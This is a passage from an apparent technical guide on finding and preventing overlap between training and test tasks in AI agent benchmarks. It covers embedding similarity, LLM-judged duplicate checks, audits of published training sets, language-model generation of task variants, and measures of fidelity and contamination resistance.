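where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |*a*| is the length of *a* as a vector. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

The paraphrase should now score well above the bag task. The new-values task will probably score high too, because only a name, two dates and an amount have changed. The must-refuse task scores exactly 1, because its instruction is identical and the fee exists only in the database, which isn't part of the embedded text.

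The similarity threshold is hard to choose. Yang, Chiang and colleagues give the example of a reworded history question whose embedding was hard to distinguish from those of other questions on the same subject. They also point out that translation can hide a duplicate unless the embedding model was trained on several languages.

*Agent-R²* reports that the average GDPval prompt had a similarity of 0.43 to its nearest training instruction and 0.46 to the nearest other GDPval prompt, while a paraphrase scored 0.93. On average, then, the test tasks are no closer to the training tasks than to each other. But an average can hide a few duplicates. If ten of the 220 GDPval prompts had a paraphrase in training at 0.93 and the rest averaged 0.41, the overall average would still be 0.43. The highest scores therefore matter more than the mean, and someone should read the pairs with those scores.

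### Retrieving candidates and judging them

A language model can read two tasks and decide whether they are equivalent, but with 200 test tasks and 10,000 training tasks there are two million pairs. Yang, Chiang and colleagues introduced a cheaper procedure, the LLM decontaminator, which has two steps for each test task:

1. Use embeddings to retrieve the *k* most similar training tasks.
2. Ask a strong language model about each of those *k* pairs, and record every pair that it judges to be the same task reworded.

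With *k* = 10, the example needs 2,000 judgments instead of two million. The embedding now only has to rank duplicates near the top, rather than separate them from other tasks.

The researchers applied the procedure to samples of two large pretraining datasets, RedPajama-Data-1T and StarCoder-Data, and found reworded versions of 8% to 18% of the coding exercises in HumanEval. They also found reworded versions of 12.8% of the exercises in CodeAlpaca, a training set that GPT-3.5 generated. The CodeAlpaca result matters for agent benchmarks because developers now generate many training tasks with language models that may have seen the test.

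The procedure misses any duplicate ranked below the top *k* matches. In a later search for duplicates of competitive programming problems, the top match was a duplicate for 28.4% of problems, but 75.9% had a duplicate in the top 100. In an agent benchmark, the ten nearest neighbours of a flight task could all come from the same template. Retrieving the nearest few tasks from each template would leave room for duplicates from other templates.

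The judge also needs the right information and a precise question. If it is given only the instructions, it will label the must-refuse task a duplicate. The question should also specify which task is the training task, because one task can teach another without the reverse being true. Training on a task that moves a flight and adds a bag teaches the agent everything it needs to add a bag, but training only on adding a bag doesn't teach it to move the flight.

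### Evidence that only agent tasks provide

Each item in most text datasets has a question and perhaps an answer. An agent configuration also has a starting state, a success check and often a reference solution, and a program can compare these without interpreting the task's wording.

| Test task | Starting state | Actions in the solution | Required change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Same | Same | Same |
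| New values | Other customer and dates | Same tools, other inputs | Same kind, other values |
| Paraphrase | Same | Same | Same |
| Must refuse | Fee differs | Same until the last step | None |
| Other template | May be the same | Mostly different | Different |

The paraphrase is easy to find by comparing the changes each task requires, without embeddings or a judge, because both success checks require the same booking to move to the same flight with the same charge. A paraphrase with new values is harder to find, but its solution still calls the same tools in the same order.

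One way to compare solutions is the edit distance, the fewest steps that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose the training solution is to find the booking, check the fee and change the flight. The new-values task has a distance of zero if the program ignores the inputs. The must-refuse task has a distance of one, because a refusal replaces the last step. The bag task has a distance of two, because its solution is to find the booking, add a bag and charge the card.

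This measure can also produce false alarms, because many airline tasks begin by finding a booking, which makes short solutions look alike. A task may also have several valid solutions. Giving more weight to steps that change a record reduces both problems. Tasks that only look something up change no records, so the builder should compare their queries and expected answers instead.

In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained one model separately on five sets of tasks, including coding and office work. Before training on coding tasks, they removed every task whose software project also appeared in any of three coding benchmarks. For the office tasks, they searched the databases, documents and files as well as the prompts.

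Comparing starting states can also show that matching text is harmless. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reports four parts of the CTC-Bench benchmark where the training and test tasks have identical specifications but different collections of items to search. A text comparison would flag all of these tasks as duplicates, although the test tasks put new values into a familiar template.

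### What audits of agent training sets find

Published audits usually report little or no overlap, mostly on the basis of shared runs of words.

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 13,565 command-line tasks for training. None of the descriptions shared 13 consecutive words with a task description in Terminal-Bench 2.0 or in TB-Lite, an easier benchmark. They ran the same check on six other training sets, and only TerminalTraj had any overlap, with 0.5% of its tasks matching Terminal-Bench and 0.2% matching TB-Lite.

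Despite that overlap, a model that Ivison and colleagues trained on TerminalTraj solved 15.9% of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the same benchmark, down from 20.5% before training. A few matching tasks are a reason to investigate but don't prove that the score is inflated.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a model to check agents' plans for safety risks and looked for runs of words that its training data shared with two test benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm. Short runs often matched because they consisted of common words, but no runs of ten or 13 words did. They conclude that their results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation. The check is too weak for that conclusion, especially because GPT-5.4 had rewritten many of the training tasks, which would break up long runs of shared words even if the underlying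 tasks resembled those in the test.

A similar problem arises when developers audit for overlap with the same rule they used to filter. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) removes generated tasks that share a 13-word sequence with Terminal-Bench. A later search for shared 13-word sequences would find none, but that would only confirm that the filter worked.

Mehta and Chen's audit was more informative. Besides counting shared 13-word runs, they flagged a test item if shared eight-word runs covered more than half of it. One version of this rule compared the item with each training task separately, and the other with the whole training text. To check the program, they planted 28 training passages in test items. All 28 produced matches, and the half-coverage rules flagged all 22 of the long passages. Without such a check, a programming error that prevented any matches would make the dataset look clean.

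Their results also show that the number of matches can be a poor measure of the number of duplicates. In HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark of office tasks, 27 of 65 tasks shared a 13-word run with the training data, but the runs were standard strings such as field names and timestamps. The half-coverage rules flagged only one item across all the benchmarks, a chart question that used common phrasing but was about a different chart. The same rules missed three items in ComplexConstraints, a benchmark of detailed written requests, that Mehta and Chen classed as near-duplicates of training prompts.

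Mehta and Chen then recalculated the gains from training without the suspect items. The gain on HANDBOOK.md fell from 12.8 to 11.0 points, and the gain on ComplexConstraints fell from 8.2 to 7.1 after they removed the three near-duplicates. This recalculation is useful in any audit because it shows how much the known overlap could matter, but it can't account for undetected duplicates.

### The search of Olmo 3's training data

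The largest search for semantic duplicates among these studies covered coding exercises and puzzles, not agent tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and searched it for duplicates of four benchmarks.

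Two of these were MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the researchers found the 0.1% most similar texts in each of five training datasets. They then picked either the 100 most similar of these texts or a random 100, and Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of problem and text. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, rechecked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged.

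Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. Duplicates were still rare. Roughly four in 10,000 training texts duplicated any given MBPP problem, because the candidates were the 0.1% of texts closest to each problem and about 40% of those sampled were duplicates.

The researchers also checked the other two benchmarks. They found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries, but the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic and has since fixed the error. Simple text matching would have found the copies if someone had run it on the reinforcement learning data.

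Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed MBPP and CodeForces pairs:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule, 50 shared characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule, 13 shared words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
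| MinHash at 0.8 or above, with 13-word matching | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Most of these duplicates differ by more than simple paraphrasing. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP sample, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Text matching is unlikely to detect such pairs. For agent tasks, the closest equivalent is two different requests with the same solution, so comparing action sequences is worthwhile.

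The removal rates may be lower than a builder would see on a new dataset, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and had probably removed many easy matches before the search. The rates therefore don't show what share of all duplicates the methods would remove from an uncleaned dataset.

The prevalence figures depend on the judge's accuracy. The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand and had the judge classify them repeatedly. The judge accepted at least 96% of the pairs labelled exact or equivalent as duplicates. When the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5% of the MBPP ones. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

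Spiesberger and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds because the judge misses more duplicates than it wrongly reports and the search covered only part of the data. This claim is convincing for MBPP, where the judge accepted a large share of the candidates. It is less certain for CodeForces, where the search confirmed 1,150 pairs, about 2.5 per problem, from up to 500 candidates for each. If the two-stage judging wrongly accepted one candidate in 200, it would produce about that many pairs even if there were no real duplicates.

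Many of the pairs are probably real duplicates. About 15% of the CodeForces duplicates restated the problem almost word for word, and duplicates became much more common as similarity increased. But a hand-labelled sample of 190 pairs is too small to show that the error rate is below one in 200, so the 75.9% figure could be too high.

### What zero overlap means

If two sets of texts share no 13-word runs, neither contains long verbatim copies from the other. Checking for this is useful because such copies can get into carefully prepared data, as the ZebraLogic case shows. But among the five flight tasks, the check would have found only the two with identical wording. It would have missed the paraphrase and any training tasks made from the same template with new values.

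The result also applies only to the fields compared. Ivison and colleagues compared task descriptions, so finding no matches doesn't rule out overlap in the files or tests that come with each task. It also doesn't rule out overlap with what the model saw before this round of training, or with what the task generator had seen.

A builder can measure how much a check misses by extending Mehta and Chen's planting test. For example, the builder could rewrite 50 test tasks by hand and add them to the training list. If the check finds 20 of them, it detects about 40% of duplicates of that kind, so it could report zero even when some exist.

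### Setting a threshold by hand

Similarity scores depend on the embedding model and on the kind of task, so a threshold from another paper is only a starting point. In the Olmo 3 search, fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% above 0.8. In an airline benchmark, all pairs could have high scores because every task mentions flights and bookings.

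The builder can find a suitable threshold by labelling a sample of pairs:

1. Pair each test task with its nearest training task and sort the pairs into bands by similarity.
2. Draw pairs at random from every band, including the lowest.
3. Have two people label each pair without seeing its score. They should decide whether learning to solve the training task would be enough to solve the test task, and mark siblings with new values separately.
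4. Multiply the share of duplicates in each band's sample by the number of pairs in the band.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 test tasks:

| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Labelled | Duplicates among those labelled | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 350 | 50 | 2 | 14 |
| Below 0.4 | 400 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

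With a threshold of 0.8, 80% of the pairs above it are duplicates, but it would miss more than half of the estimated 94 duplicates. A threshold of 0.6 would catch about 85% of the duplicates, but it would also flag 170 pairs that are not duplicates.

Finding no duplicates in 50 pairs from the lowest band is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, the band's 400 pairs would contain 24 more duplicates, and the threshold of 0.6 would catch only 68% of all duplicates. Labelling another 100 pairs from the band would narrow the range considerably.

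A missed duplicate can inflate the score, while a false alarm usually removes only one training task out of thousands. This favours a low threshold, with a person or a language model reading the flagged pairs before anything is deleted. The builder should fix the threshold before seeing how it changes the agent's score, since otherwise someone could tune it on the test.

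## Using a language model to make configurations different

Once a builder has removed duplicates and held out whole groups of tasks, few may be left. The airline part of τ²-bench has only 50 tasks, and someone had to write each one, set up its records and work out the right answer. Training an agent can take thousands of tasks. Developers therefore often have a language model change existing configurations into new ones (perturbation) or write new ones from scratch. This is cheap; Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) spent $725 generating 278 customer-service tasks in *A Matter of TASTE*.

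Developers also want tasks that models haven't seen. *CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programming, adds 72 variants to 43 textbook problems, partly because the variants' descriptions don't appear in the textbook. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) turns real code changes into short, casual requests, so that searching for a request's wording won't lead to the original discussion. The paper claims no more than this, because a model may still have seen the original code.

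The procedure has seven steps:

1. Split the parents between training and test.
2. Choose which parts of a configuration may change.
3. Ask the model for a variant, with explicit constraints.
4. Carry the change through to the environment and the success check.
5. Run a reference solution to show that the variant can be solved.
6. Reject near-duplicates.
7. Record each variant's parent.

### Splitting the parents and choosing what may change

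The builder has to split the tasks into training and test sets before generating variants, so that no test variant comes from the same original task as a training variant. The builder should also keep training tasks out of the prompts that produce test variants, since a model may copy from its examples. If the builder skips either step, many test variants will have a training task as their closest match.

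Here is what could change in the flight task, "Move Ana Ruiz's flight from 3 May to 5 May if the fee is under $50", where the fee is $40:

| What changes | Example | What must change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Ana Ruiz can't fly on 3 May. Put her on the 5 May flight if that costs less than $50" | Usually nothing |
| Values | Tom Okafor, 11 June to 14 June, limit $80, fee $65 | Database records, expected booking and charge |
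| Starting state | The 5 May flight is full | Expected result, now no change |
| Goal | Move the flight and add a bag | Expected booking and charges, reference solution |
| Solution | The database no longer lists the fee, so the agent must work it out from two fares | Database records, reference solution |

The choice depends on the claim that the score should support. Only a new goal or solution comes close to being a new problem.

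Combining changes can make a task impossible. For example, a new goal might be to add a bag to a booking that is already cancelled in the new starting state. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robotics benchmark, allows changes to objects, layout, instructions, tasks and surroundings, and limits the size of each change. It never combines a new task with any other type of change, to avoid tasks the robot can't carry out.

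### Prompting the model

The prompt should contain the whole parent configuration, the available tools and the airline's policy, and it should state what may change and what may not. For new values, it could be:

> Change the customer, both dates, the limit and the fee. Choose the customer and flights from the attached records. Keep the fee below the limit. Do not change what the customer wants or the steps needed to do it.

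Asking the model for a list of edits instead of a complete new configuration lets a program reject any edit to a part that should stay the same. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which tests how agents cope with missing or irrelevant information, divides the work between models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro first identifies the parts that can change without altering the underlying task. A model then receives examples of the chosen kind of edit and writes a new one, and a separate model reviews the result.

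A likely fault at this step is that the model rewords the task without changing it. If asked for a new goal, it might return "Ana Ruiz would rather travel on 5 May" and keep the same limit. A sign of this fault is that the parent task's solution still passes the variant's check.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) indicates how often a change fails to take effect. A language model altered SWE-bench tasks in two ways, each of which should have made the original repair fail. The researchers then tested the altered tasks with the original repair and with one that changed nothing. At least one of these repairs passed in 8.8% of the tasks altered the first way and 3.4% of those altered the second way, and the researchers removed those tasks.

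### When a new fee reverses the right answer

Suppose the model ignores the instruction about the fee and returns this variant:

| | Parent | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ana Ruiz | Tom Okafor |
| Dates | 3 May to 5 May | 11 June to 14 June |
| Limit | $50 | $80 |
| Fee | $40 | $95 |
| Check copied from the parent | Seat on 5 May, $40 charge | Seat on 14 June, $95 charge |
| Right answer | Seat on 5 May, $40 charge | No change |

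The agent should now refuse, but the check passes only if it makes the change. A careful agent fails and a careless one passes.

This variant looks valid because the instruction makes sense and the records exist. If the reference solution is a list of tool calls copied from the parent with new values, running it won't reveal the error, because it will rebook the flight, charge $95 and pass the check.

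A mismatch between the database and the instruction is easier to find. If the airline has no flight on 14 June, the reference solution stops with an error. *EntWorld* (2026), a benchmark of office software, largely avoids such mismatches by filling its templates from real database records. It also runs each task's queries to confirm that they work and return a result, then undoes any changes. This check would not catch the $95 fee, because the query finds the booking whatever the fee is.

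The safest remedy is to have a program work out the expected result from the new values. If the fee is below the limit, the expected result is a new seat and a charge equal to the fee. Otherwise, it is no change. The program also correctly handles a fee of exactly $80, which a person could easily mistake for "under $80". The builder can then create reversed versions on purpose.

*E-Bench* (2026) takes the expected result from a model's own actions. The model changes the database, a program records the changes, and the model writes a request for them. The check is certain to match what the model did, but the request may not, so three other models attempt the task, and the builders keep it only if at least two make the recorded changes. Capable models would probably refuse to pay $95 when the limit is $80, so this test would probably reject the faulty variant.

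Sometimes the check needs a new kind of condition. When *AgentPerturb* removes information that the agent needs, the new check passes only if the agent asks for that information before the simulated user provides it.

### Testing that a variant can be solved

A good check passes the reference solution and fails everything else. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), a model writes each task with a solution and some close but wrong attempts. A program keeps the task only if the code runs, the solution passes and the wrong attempts fail. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* requires the reference solution to score 1.0 and an untouched workspace to score at most 0.3.

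The second requirement causes trouble when the right answer is to refuse. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* reports that 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks counted as solved when the agent took no action, and it removes those tasks to reduce noise. A builder who does the same may remove every task in which the agent should leave the booking unchanged, and an agent that always agrees to requests will then look better than it is. The builder could instead pair the $95 variant with an otherwise identical $65 variant and give credit only for solving both. Agents that do nothing and agents that always rebook would both fail.

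A working reference solution also doesn't show that the agent has enough information to find it. For example, the instruction might leave out Tom Okafor's new date even though the reference solution contains it. Keren and colleagues tested for this by having a language model attempt each task in conversation with the simulated customer. The model received the correct tool calls in random order with some inputs hidden, so it had to get the missing details from the customer or the database.

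They tested this verifier on original τ²-bench tasks, using a corrected edition of the benchmark to identify the faulty ones. It passed none of the eight faulty airline tasks and, judging by the published rates, about two of the nine faulty retail tasks. It also rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail tasks.

Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid. That is true if about one task in ten is faulty, as in their retail sample. If half of the generated tasks were faulty and the retail rates still applied, about one in five that passed would be faulty.

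Human review is therefore worth the effort for a test set. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents with emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions automatically and also reviewed all 580 test tasks by hand. The manual review found 101 tasks (17%) that needed correction.

### Changed difficulty and the generating model's style

A valid variant can still be much harder or easier than its parent. For example, if Ana Ruiz in the parent has one booking and Tom Okafor in the variant has four, the agent has to find out which booking Tom means. If a model with no exposure to the parents scores differently on the variants than on the parents, this indicates that the difficulty has changed.

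Keren and colleagues deliberately made tasks harder by adding misleading records, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants, and by making the customers vaguer and less cooperative. In a trial with two agents, success rates fell by 36% to 55% when a Gemini model made these changes and by 16% to 37% when GPT-5.2 did. Which model generates the changes can therefore affect difficulty considerably, even with the same instructions.

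Filtering changes difficulty too. *E-Bench* uses three models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1, as validators. It drops tasks that fewer than two of them solve, and tasks that a weak model solves easily. The first rule removes faulty tasks, but it also removes valid tasks that are too hard for the validators, which may inflate their own scores on the finished benchmark.

A related risk is that the generating model writes in a style it finds easy. Its requests may mention details in the order it likes to look them up, or use its favourite solution. The builder can test for this by having two models each write half of the variants and then testing both models on all of them. The results might look like these invented ones:

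| Agent | Tasks written by model A | Tasks written by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 62% | 64% |

Model A does 10 points better on its own tasks and model B does 2 points better on its own, so the average home advantage is 6 points. If one model's tasks are harder than the other's, one figure rises and the other falls by the same amount, so the average stays the same.

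Models don't always have an advantage on tasks written by models from the same family. Gemini models wrote Keren and colleagues' tasks and made them harder. With a Gemini model playing the customer, the two Gemini agents' scores on airline tasks fell by 37 and 38 points, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2. Qwen-32B's score also fell by 37 points, so the cause is probably not specific to Gemini.

Using a different model as judge reduces the risk that the judge shares the writer's preferences. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), GPT-5 mini altered coding problems, a Qwen model judged the results, and three researchers checked a sample of 100. One type of alteration removed details from the problems, and the judge rated only 61% of the results as natural.

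### Rejecting near-duplicates and keeping records

Besides checking for duplicates across the split, the builder should compare each variant with the others on the same side, whether they come from the same parent or a different one. Near-duplicates on the same side don't leak anything, but they add little information.

Each variant's record should include its parent, the model that generated it, the prompt, the edits and the results of the checks. If someone later makes variants of variants, their records should lead back to the original parent, so that all of that parent's descendants stay together in either the training set or the test set.

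### How alike language-model outputs are

If a builder asks a model for a new version of the flight task in 50 separate requests, every version may be valid, but many may repeat the same customer, dates and fee. This is because the model writes each version without access to the others.

This tendency is strong in short answers. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, up to eight times each. For 28 of the prompts, a single word made up at least 80% of the answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree". When Parikh asked for any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

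The models' answers are more concentrated than word frequency would predict. On average, the most popular answer in a category had a share of 63%, but its share would have been 12% if the models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text. People's answers were less concentrated than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

Language models also repeat themselves in longer answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river or a weaver.

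A reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues weakens the embedding evidence. According to Parikh, it found that 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers also exceeded the original study's similarity threshold, although some excess similarity remained. Parikh's own results don't have this problem because they are based on exact matches.

Using several models adds less variety than a builder might hope. Parikh's percentages already combine the answers of 105 models, and Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses. Two teams working independently could therefore generate some of the same tasks, one for training and the other for a test.

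Language models also repeat solutions. Keren and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna the policy, the tools and the existing solutions and asked it for 100 sequences of airline tool calls, but only 56 were distinct. Their own sampling program produced 68 distinct sequences of the same lengths, so some of the repetition occurs because there are few possible short sequences. Human authors repeat solutions too, since the 50 original airline tasks have only 30 distinct ones.

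*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems by 16 models and concluded that the models can write varied poems but tend not to. When the prompts were rare or unusual, the variety came close to that of human poets. A benchmark builder can therefore generate many more variants than needed and discard the repeats, or give every request a different starting point.

Keren and colleagues start each task from a different tool sequence. *Agent World Model* (2026) generates scenarios from the domain names of 100 popular websites, uses embeddings to remove similar ones, and limits the number from any one category. This leaves 1,000 scenarios, with ten tasks generated for each.

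Telling the model which values to avoid is less effective. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. On average, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. When the researchers banned the common names, other names became common instead, and the share of real names fell by more than half. Parikh's data have the same pattern, since most models name ketchup when asked for a condiment, and 91% of the other answers are mustard.

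Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success with a program that tracks names across stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for names and proposes five sets of names to fill them, and the program favours sets whose names have rarely appeared before. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from asking the model for several sets, which cut matches by 89% even without the program.

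### The effective number of values

A count of different values can be misleading, because a model may use a few of them most of the time. The effective number of values corrects for this. If the model chooses value *i* with probability *p*ᵢ,

*N*ₑ = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …).

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two independent choices match. If a model chooses evenly among 200 names, *N*ₑ is 200. If it chooses among 1,000 names but picks one 30% of the time and splits the other 70% evenly among the rest, *N*ₑ is about 11. Parikh's 105 models gave 122 different words when asked for any word, but the effective number was below five.

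Among *n* configurations there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/*N*ₑ. With 50 configurations and 200 effective values, the expected number of matching pairs is 1,225/200, or about 6. The table compares this with other sources of names:

| Source of 50 names | Effective number | Expected matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a 7.3% chance of a match | 14 | 89 |
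| Model with 200 effective names | 200 | 6 |
| Model with a 0.4% chance of a match | 250 | 5 |
| Random draws from a list of 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 |
| The same list, using each name once | Not applicable | 0 |

A name that occurs six times produces 15 matching pairs, so 89 pairs don't mean 89 surplus tasks.

The builder can estimate *N*ₑ from a trial batch by dividing the number of pairs of variants by the number of pairs that match. For example, 50 trial variants form 1,225 pairs. If the names match in 27 of those pairs, the estimate is 1,225/27, or about 45.

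Two tasks with the same customer name are not duplicates if everything else differs. If the model chose each value independently, the effective number of combinations would be the product of the effective numbers for each field. With 14 names, 20 pairs of dates and five fees, that would be 1,400 combinations and about one matching pair among 50 tasks. But the model may well give the same customer the same dates each time, so the builder should also count matches on whole combinations.

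In a value-disjoint split, no name can appear in both the training and test tasks. With 40 training tasks, 10 test tasks and 14 effective names, the expected number of training-test pairs that share a name is 400/14, or about 29.

### Drawing values by rule

A program can avoid these repeats by drawing the values from a fixed list. It can shuffle the list, use each name once and keep separate lists for training and test, as Normann and colleagues did. It can also control which answer is right. If the limit is $80, the program might draw fees from $20 to $79 for tasks where the agent should rebook and from $80 to $150 for tasks where the agent should refuse.

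Rules can also guarantee that a task has a solution. *OdysseyArena* (2026) draws the details of each task from fixed ranges and uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to make sure a valid solution exists. Normann and colleagues' generators produce a reference solution with each task, and a program uses that solution to check that the security weakness can be exploited.

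A program that fills in names and fees can't create new kinds of requests. It can also produce nonsense, such as a return flight before the outbound one, unless someone writes a rule against it. A short list of values still limits variety, since 24 possible values can never provide more than 24 effective ones.

A sensible approach is to have a language model write new goals and wordings, and a program choose the values and compute the right answer. This prevents the most common errors in the flight example, but the wordings still need to be checked for repetition.

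### Three published cases

*On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) reworded requests that a model must turn into a call to a software function. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote bug reports and feature requests from two SWE-bench benchmarks in the style of real users. Keren and colleagues built new tasks in the existing τ²-bench environments. Scores fell in all three studies, for different reasons in each.

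| Study | What changed | How the researchers checked validity | Discarded | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor | Wording of 200 requests | One author read 50 | No faults found in the 50 | −14 points, nine models |
| Kim and colleagues | Wording and amount of information | Two people rated samples, a model rated every task | 22 of 403 | −6.4 points, seven models |
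| Keren and colleagues | Solutions, records and customer behaviour | Rule checks and the verifier | Failed tasks regenerated or replaced | −23 points on airline tasks, 11 pairings of agent and customer |

Most of the drop on reworded function calls probably came from the success check. One request asked about humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the reworded version said "Miami,FL". Models entered "Miami, FL" as the location, which is correct but wasn't on the list of accepted answers.

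Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found that 70% to 90% of errors on the reworded requests were mismatched values of this general kind. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 96.5% to 82.5%. At that rate, mismatched values would account for 12 to 16 points of its errors, about as much as the whole 14-point drop. Some of those mismatches could be real mistakes, but the result is poor evidence that rewording confuses models.

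Reading the 50 requests didn't reveal the problem, because the rewording had kept the meaning. To find it, the reviewer would have had to compare each new request with the list of accepted answers. Rewording is less likely to break a check on the final state of a database, because the booking has the same flight number however the customer describes the date.

Kim and colleagues rewrote issues from SWE-bench. They started with 1,229 and kept the 403 that contained every type of information they wanted to vary. GPT-5.4 sorted each issue's sentences by type, such as the failure, the steps to reproduce it and the desired behaviour, and then rewrote them in a casual style. GPT-5.6 Terra judged the results, and the researchers removed 22 issues, leaving 381. The code and hidden tests stayed the same.

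All seven models solved fewer tasks when the requests resembled those of real users, which usually state only the problem. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The wording itself seems to have made little difference. When the rewritten requests kept all the information, average success was unchanged for bug fixes and 1.8 points lower for feature requests. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant.

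Removing the description of the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered success by 8 points on average. The hidden tests hadn't changed, so some may have required behaviour that the shorter report no longer mentioned, which could make those tasks nearly impossible rather than just harder.

The judge's ratings of the rewriting matched human ratings 99% of the time, partly because nearly all the rewritten requests were good. Its macro-F1, which gives each rating category equal weight, was only 0.75. The judge was therefore probably less reliable on the rare bad requests it was meant to find, and more than 22 tasks may have been faulty.

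Keren and colleagues' new customer-service tasks are much harder than the originals by design. The average airline solution has 11.4 tool calls, up from 2.8. No agent solved 15 of the tasks, but the researchers read all 15 and found them valid, so these tasks may just be too hard for current agents. They suggest that high scores on the original benchmark may reflect saturation rather than robust ability. But because the new tasks are also longer, the drop in scores can't measure how much the agents had memorised.

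## Whether rewritten configurations remove the advantage

Rewriting can fail in two ways. An agent that has seen the original tasks may keep its advantage on the rewritten ones, in which case rewording doesn't fix a leaked benchmark. An agent trained on rewritten tasks may also have an advantage on the originals, even if its training set contains none of the test's text. Most controlled experiments on both problems use question-answering and coding tests, where researchers can deliberately expose a model to a benchmark and measure the effect.

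### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, studied whether seeing the original items still helps a model after the items are rewritten. They measured fidelity by comparing a model's results on the original and rewritten items when it had seen neither. They measured contamination resistance by comparing that model's results on the rewritten items with those of a copy trained on the originals.

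For item *i*, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the unexposed model gets the original right and 0 if it doesn't. Let *y*ᵢ be its result on the rewritten item, and *z*ᵢ the exposed model's result on the rewritten item. For *n* items,

fidelity = 1 − (|*x*₁ − *y*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ|) / *n*

resistance = 1 − (|*y*₁ − *z*₁| + … + |*y*ₙ − *z*ₙ|) / *n*

Each is the share of items on which the two results match. Here is an invented example with five items:

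| Item | Unexposed model, original | Unexposed model, rewritten | Exposed model, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The unexposed model's results on items 2 and 4 changed after rewriting, so fidelity is 0.6. Comparing averages would miss these changes because the model scores 60% on both versions. The exposed model's results differ from the unexposed model's only on item 2, so resistance is 0.8.

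A builder needs to measure both fidelity and resistance. Unchanged items have a fidelity of 1 but may have poor resistance. Replacing a maths test with history questions would probably give high resistance, but the new test would no longer measure maths ability. Sun and colleagues point out that new items with low fidelity may test something else or be harder, which doesn't make them bad but does mean that someone should check them by hand.

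### Twenty ways to rewrite a benchmark

Sun and colleagues began with 14 models and dropped four that showed signs of having already seen a benchmark. They trained the remaining ten, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary training examples and made one pass over the mixture. For intensive contamination, they made three passes over the benchmark alone.

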